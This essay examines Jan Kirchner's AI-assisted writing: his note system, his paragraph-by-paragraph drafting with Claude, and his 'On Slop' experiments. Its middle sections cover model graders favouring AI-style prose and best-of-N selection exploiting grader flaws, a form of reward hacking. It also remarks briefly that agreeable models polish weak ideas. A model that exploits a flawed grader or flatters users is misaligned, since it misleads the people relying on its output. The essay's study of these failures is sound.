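If the two weeks of work came to 80 hours and #IAN helped with about sixty essays, it needed to save Kirchner 80 minutes per essay to make up for the time he spent building it, plus the time he spent waiting for it and choosing among its outputs. That is possible for someone who struggles to get started, but Kirchner never measured the time saved. He also built #IAN on holiday and called it "a marvelous experience", so he may not have given up any research to do it.

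Gwern is sceptical of personal note systems because they need "a lot of work for what is, for most people, little gain". IAN v2 reduces the work, since the model writes the pages and Kirchner only corrects them. He also hoped it might make research effortless enough for him to publish more, but it evidently didn't, since his next post came almost nine months later. His main aim this time, though, was to preserve his memories, and he may not know for years whether that was worth the work.

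## How he writes, and how he edits AI drafts

In his archive, Kirchner summarises his 2022 essay "TSPSIs and How I Write" as "Writing about writing and having written, and self-referentiality", with some musings on AI. He was still using #IAN to help with his posts then. By 2026 he was drafting them with Claude, a process he describes in "On Slop" and in a comment below it. He presents "On Slop" as part of a series with "On Automatic Ideas" and an essay about fashion.

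### From idea to published essay

A post usually begins with a conversation or a subject Kirchner keeps returning to. He mulls the idea over for weeks, then runs experiments or works out the argument with Claude's help. Once the argument seems solid, he asks himself what someone he respects would say if they thought he was wrong. He drops about half of his ideas at this stage.

For the ones that survive, he makes an ordered list of what he calls beats: claims, references, simulation results and occasionally pop culture. He gives Claude all the beats for the first section but asks for only one paragraph. He edits or rewrites that paragraph before moving on to the next, and finds that Claude gradually picks up what he wants. Then he makes several passes to cut side-arguments or move them to footnotes, make the terminology consistent, and check that his claims have good sources. Posting as Jan,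 he admits that he sometimes gets lazy and that he would always find at least half a dozen fixes in one more pass, but he publishes anyway because the alternative is to publish nothing.

It makes sense to look for objections before writing any prose, when dropping an idea is still easy. Kirchner also thinks a model is unlikely to do this for him. Companies train their models to be agreeable, so a model will polish a weak idea that he should abandon. But an imagined critic can only raise objections that Kirchner can think of himself.

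Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, never uses AI output in his newsletter, Interconnects. In *I wrote an AI textbook*, he says he accepted a few of Claude's phrases late in editing his book. He calls this a slippery slope and says it made him appreciate his rule. Kirchner has no such rule, so the quality of a post depends on how carefully he rewrites each paragraph. Readers noticed when he hadn't rewritten carefully, and he wrote *On Slop* partly as an apology.

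### Bad thought and bad style

Kirchner argues that people use the word "slop" for two different things. One is bad thought, meaning writing that is superficial, contradictory or incoherent. Such writing is much older than language models, but a model can quickly turn a half-formed idea into a confident-looking page. The other is a register, the style of AI prose, whose typical words have become a joke and whose cadences are now recognisable too.

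Kirchner considers it rational for readers to avoid the AI register, because it tends to occur with poor thinking. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 out of 100 posts are in the register, and that 40 of those are badly thought out, compared with 20 of the other 50. Someone who skips the register reads 50 posts, of which 30 are good, and misses ten good ones. A writer with something to say therefore has a reason to remove the register. If everyone removed it and changed nothing else, readers would face 100 posts, only 40 of them good, without their quickest way of telling which.

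So Kirchner wants a separate remedy for each problem. The writer has to think hard about the argument before giving it to the model, and then remove the signs of the register from the result. A product test by the newsletter Every, *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026), gives some support for treating the problems separately. The tester found that a new lab's model wrote less predictably, but not necessarily better.

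### An earlier attempt to measure taste

Kirchner had already tried to measure taste in January 2023. In *this week in fashion*, he describes becoming obsessed with a Netflix design competition over Christmas. He downloaded *Vogue*'s archive, dating back to 1892, and used software to cut out the outfits. He then used a model called CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers, much as his team had done with alignment articles. His partner made about 1,000 choices between outfits, which he used to train a reward model, a program that scores things by how much a person is likely to prefer them.

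Kirchner doesn't give his formula, but reward models usually assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where *r* is the score. Two outfits with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the favourite, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

He ranked the whole archive and showed his partner the top 15, which she thought captured her taste pretty well. He then tried to get her to rate another 20,000 images, but she didn't. Her approval is encouraging, but many people might have liked fifteen striking outfits from *Vogue*. Holding back some of her choices and testing whether the model could predict them would have been more informative.

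One reader who tried the public version of the tool expected her choices to be circular, because she was sometimes looking for office clothes and sometimes for a party dress. If someone consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Kirchner replied that the model would give all three options the same score, and that accidental inconsistencies would average out. That is a reasonable way to handle mistakes, but this reader had two fairly clear tastes, and equal scores would make it look as if she had none.

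### The grader picks a worse paragraph

In *On Slop*, Kirchner treats good prose as one more skill to teach a model. His general recipe is to choose a skill the model lacks, devise a measurement that its current output fails, then try the standard techniques and keep those that improve the score. If the measurement holds up under heavy optimization, it can also be used to train the model.

He tried this on a paragraph about Arnold Schwarzenegger from his essay on why the tails sometimes don't come apart. The paragraph argues that reaching the top of several fields is much rarer than reaching the top of one, because the probabilities multiply. A shared cause such as drive might correlate these successes, but correlations weaken at the extremes, so someone like Schwarzenegger "plausibly shouldn't exist".

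Kirchner liked the content but not the language, so he reduced the paragraph to a brief of four bullet points. He had a model write five new versions from the brief and a model grader choose the best. The winner began with "Here's the puzzle", called the product rule "brutal", and ended with "And yet there he is." It also exaggerated the brief's point that correlations weaken at extreme values, claiming that knowing one trait is at its maximum tells you "almost nothing" about the other.

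Kirchner thought the winner was worse than the paragraph he had started with. He doesn't show the other four, so it's unclear whether the grader passed over a better one or all five were bad. He then compared human-written paragraphs with model rewrites, without knowing which was which. He preferred the human version 90% of the time, and the grader preferred it 5% of the time. If they judged the same pairs, they agreed on between 5% and 15% of them, far below the 50% expected from coin tosses.

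He suspects that training has made the grader treat this register as good writing, so that it doesn't notice the register, "the way a fish has no concept of water".

### Other evidence about model graders

Other researchers have found the same bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews by humans above those by AI systems, but a Qwen model judging overall usefulness gave the humans an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2490. A lead of 400 Elo points means about ten wins for every loss, so this gap implies that the human reviews would almost never win. The Qwen model agreed moderately well with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, but much less well on whether the analysis was sound, which is harder to check.

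*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of short stories written by people and by AI. Nothing in the texts identified their source. Human readers found the two groups of stories largely indistinguishable in quality, though they rated the AI ones higher for authenticity and elaboration. A model judge gave the AI stories higher scores overall, and its scores differed significantly from the human ones on all 11 qualities tested. On some qualities, it gave every AI story the same score, even when the stories came from different models, so a grader like that would be useless for choosing the best of five drafts.

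There are at least two possible explanations. *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025) cites Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that reward models give too much weight to superficial features such as length, structure and jargon. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that when a model polished human-written papers while keeping their content, the papers became statistically more like AI-written ones and their scores from model reviewers improved. This fits Kirchner's suspicion, although polishing may also have made some papers clearer.

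*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether AI judges favour models from their own family, and its results are more reassuring. Gemma and Llama favoured theirs by about 4 and 3 percentage points, while Qwen was about 3 points harsher on its own. But the researchers compared each judge only with the other model judges, so the test would not show whether all of them overrated AI prose.

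### Why choosing harder makes things worse

Researchers call Kirchner's first method best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of drafts. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a larger N makes it more likely that one of the drafts is strong. A larger N can also make it easier to find a draft that exploits any flaws in the grader.

A simple calculation shows how much the grader matters. Suppose the grader's scores and the true quality of the drafts both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is ρ. Compared with an average draft, the expected quality of the chosen one, in standard deviations, is

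ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.16 for five draws and 2.51 for a hundred. With a correlation of 0.5, picking the best of five improves quality by 0.58 standard deviations, and the best of a hundred by 1.25. With a correlation of −0.5, these gains become losses of the same size, so the writer would do better to take the first draft.

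A grader that is right on average can still fail in this way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses problems with checkable answers, where the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among the very highest scores. If the scores of wrong answers vary widely enough, a few of them will outscore all the right ones once enough answers are sampled. Something similar could happen with prose if a grader usually rates good paragraphs highly but occasionally gives a showy one an enormous score.

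Kirchner says that picking the draft with the lowest score doesn't simply turn a grader this bad into a good one, because the highest and lowest of several scores behave differently unless the distribution is symmetric. If F is the probability that one draft scores at or below some level, the probability that the highest of *n* drafts does so is Fⁿ, and the probability that the lowest does so is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ.

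For example, suppose one draft in ten is garbled and the grader gives garbled drafts the lowest scores. With five drafts, the highest-scoring one is garbled only if all five are, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The lowest-scoring one is garbled if any of the five is, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The grader may also give plain prose low scores, but choosing the lowest-scoring draft will often select a garbled one.

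### A detector and a panel of critics

Kirchner replaced the grader with two tools, one for each kind of slop. For the register, he uses a program that counts a paragraph's matches with a fixed list of words and statistical patterns. For bad thought, he uses a panel of model critics. Each critic follows a strict rubric to look for only one class of defect, and gives no overall verdict. He says each critic needs a strong model working at high effort, or it will miss a lot.

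When the panel flags a sentence, a model acting as the writer gets detailed feedback and tries to rewrite the sentence. If the new version raises the detector's count, the program rejects it and the writer tries again. The critics narrow their focus as the draft improves. After six rounds, the count is usually at or near zero. The critics almost always still have complaints, but few are serious.

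This is a better design than the first one. A narrow question is easier to answer than "which paragraph is best?", as the literature-review judge's better performance on coverage also suggests. The detector is a fixed program, so it can't become biased toward the register. A writer could still pass it by using tired phrases that aren't on the list. Kirchner acknowledges that it is hackable and relies on not optimizing against it too hard. The fall in complaints is also hard to interpret, since the critics may be finding fewer faults partly because they check for fewer.

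The final Schwarzenegger paragraph is plain and easy to follow, though Kirchner finds it a bit flat. It also states that the chance of one person reaching the extreme in bodybuilding, acting, real estate and politics is "orders of magnitude below one in eight billion". Whether that is true depends on what counts as extreme. If it means one person in a thousand in each field, and the fields are independent, the chance is one in a trillion, and we would expect 0.008 such people among eight billion. If it means one in a hundred, we would expect 80. The paragraph gives no figure, and only asserts that allowing for correlation still leaves the expected number below one. According to Kirchner, the one problem the pipeline still flagged was that traits can't literally "see" anything.

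The gap was already in the original paragraph, and six rounds of sentence-by-sentence criticism didn't close it, though it matters less in an opening paragraph meant to set up a puzzle. The rewrite also mentions real estate, which appears in neither the original nor the brief. Kirchner searches for objections before he starts drafting, and that is still the better time to catch this kind of problem.

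The style guide Claude Code wrote for Kirchner failed, and he thought it also made the model noticeably less intelligent. Listing what to avoid worked better for him than describing what to imitate, although he tested the guide only informally.

### The blind test

To check that he wasn't fooling himself, Kirchner tested the pipeline on 40 paragraphs he hadn't used to develop the method. Without being told which was which, he compared its version of each paragraph with the human original and with a single rewrite by a leading model. The pipeline's versions clearly beat the single rewrites and were about as good as the originals.

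The improvement over ordinary model prose is probably real. Kirchner had earlier preferred human text to model rewrites 90% of the time, but he preferred it to the pipeline's text only about half the time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large change, provided the two sets of paragraphs were similar. The test can't separate the detector's effect from the critics'.

Equality with human writing is much less certain. For a result near 50%, the margin of error with 40 comparisons is

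1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percentage points either way. Kirchner's true preference for the originals could therefore be nearly two in three. He was also the only judge, had built the system he was testing, and knew some of the originals, although he got some of those wrong.

Other readers might not share his taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by expert writers with passages by AI. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples in its prompt, the odds that the trained readers would choose the human passage for quality were nearly eight to one. The general readers favoured the AI passages, but they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared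 with 0.41 for the trained readers. A grader that looks badly wrong to Kirchner might therefore suit some of his readers well, and his approval is weak evidence of what the others would prefer.

The experiments cost about $300 in API fees that month. Kirchner expects the price to fall, but he doesn't say what the finished pipeline costs per essay, which another writer would need to know. His detector found 11.21 matches per thousand words in *On Slop*, well above the near-zero counts he usually gets after six rounds. Some of the matches may come from the bad paragraphs the essay quotes.

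### Does this refute Lambert?

Kirchner uses the result to argue against Lambert's March 2026 essay, *Lossy self-improvement*. By Kirchner's summary, Lambert thinks AI can improve a single score but can't do real research, which means improving many things that conflict. Lambert also gives writing as an example of something AI can't do. Kirchner replies that removing slop is also a fuzzy matter of taste, but that an ordinary loop of measuring and revising made quick progress on it.

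Lambert expects AI to become central to building better AI, but he thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. One source of friction is that AI can automate too narrow a part of research. He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents, because their ideas are similar and they need human supervision, and he expects people to keep control of the computing budget. He mentions writing only to compare it with research. He says models mostly stop improving at writing because people's preferences conflict, whereas he expects them to stall at research because there are too many possible approaches and goals.

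In *Why AI writing is mid*, he says AI companies put other goals ahead of style and train their models for an average user, which suppresses any distinctive voice. He believes someone could train a model to write very well, though he didn't expect it to come close to the best human writers within a few years.

Kirchner's experiment avoids the difficulty Lambert describes because it had only one judge, so there was no disagreement between judges. Kirchner also did the most research-like parts himself. He noticed that the first grader gave high scores to bad prose, worked out what to measure instead, and decided when the result was good enough. The models then improved the text against the measures he had chosen, which Lambert already expects them to do well. The experiment does support Kirchner's narrower claim that careful measurement can work even on a task that depends on taste.

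Kirchner concedes that errors are hard to catch when evaluation is difficult or expensive, and that in alignment research they could be catastrophic. For example, he discovered the problem with his first grader only by reading the paragraphs himself. That took very little time, since he had only a few paragraphs about Arnold Schwarzenegger to read.
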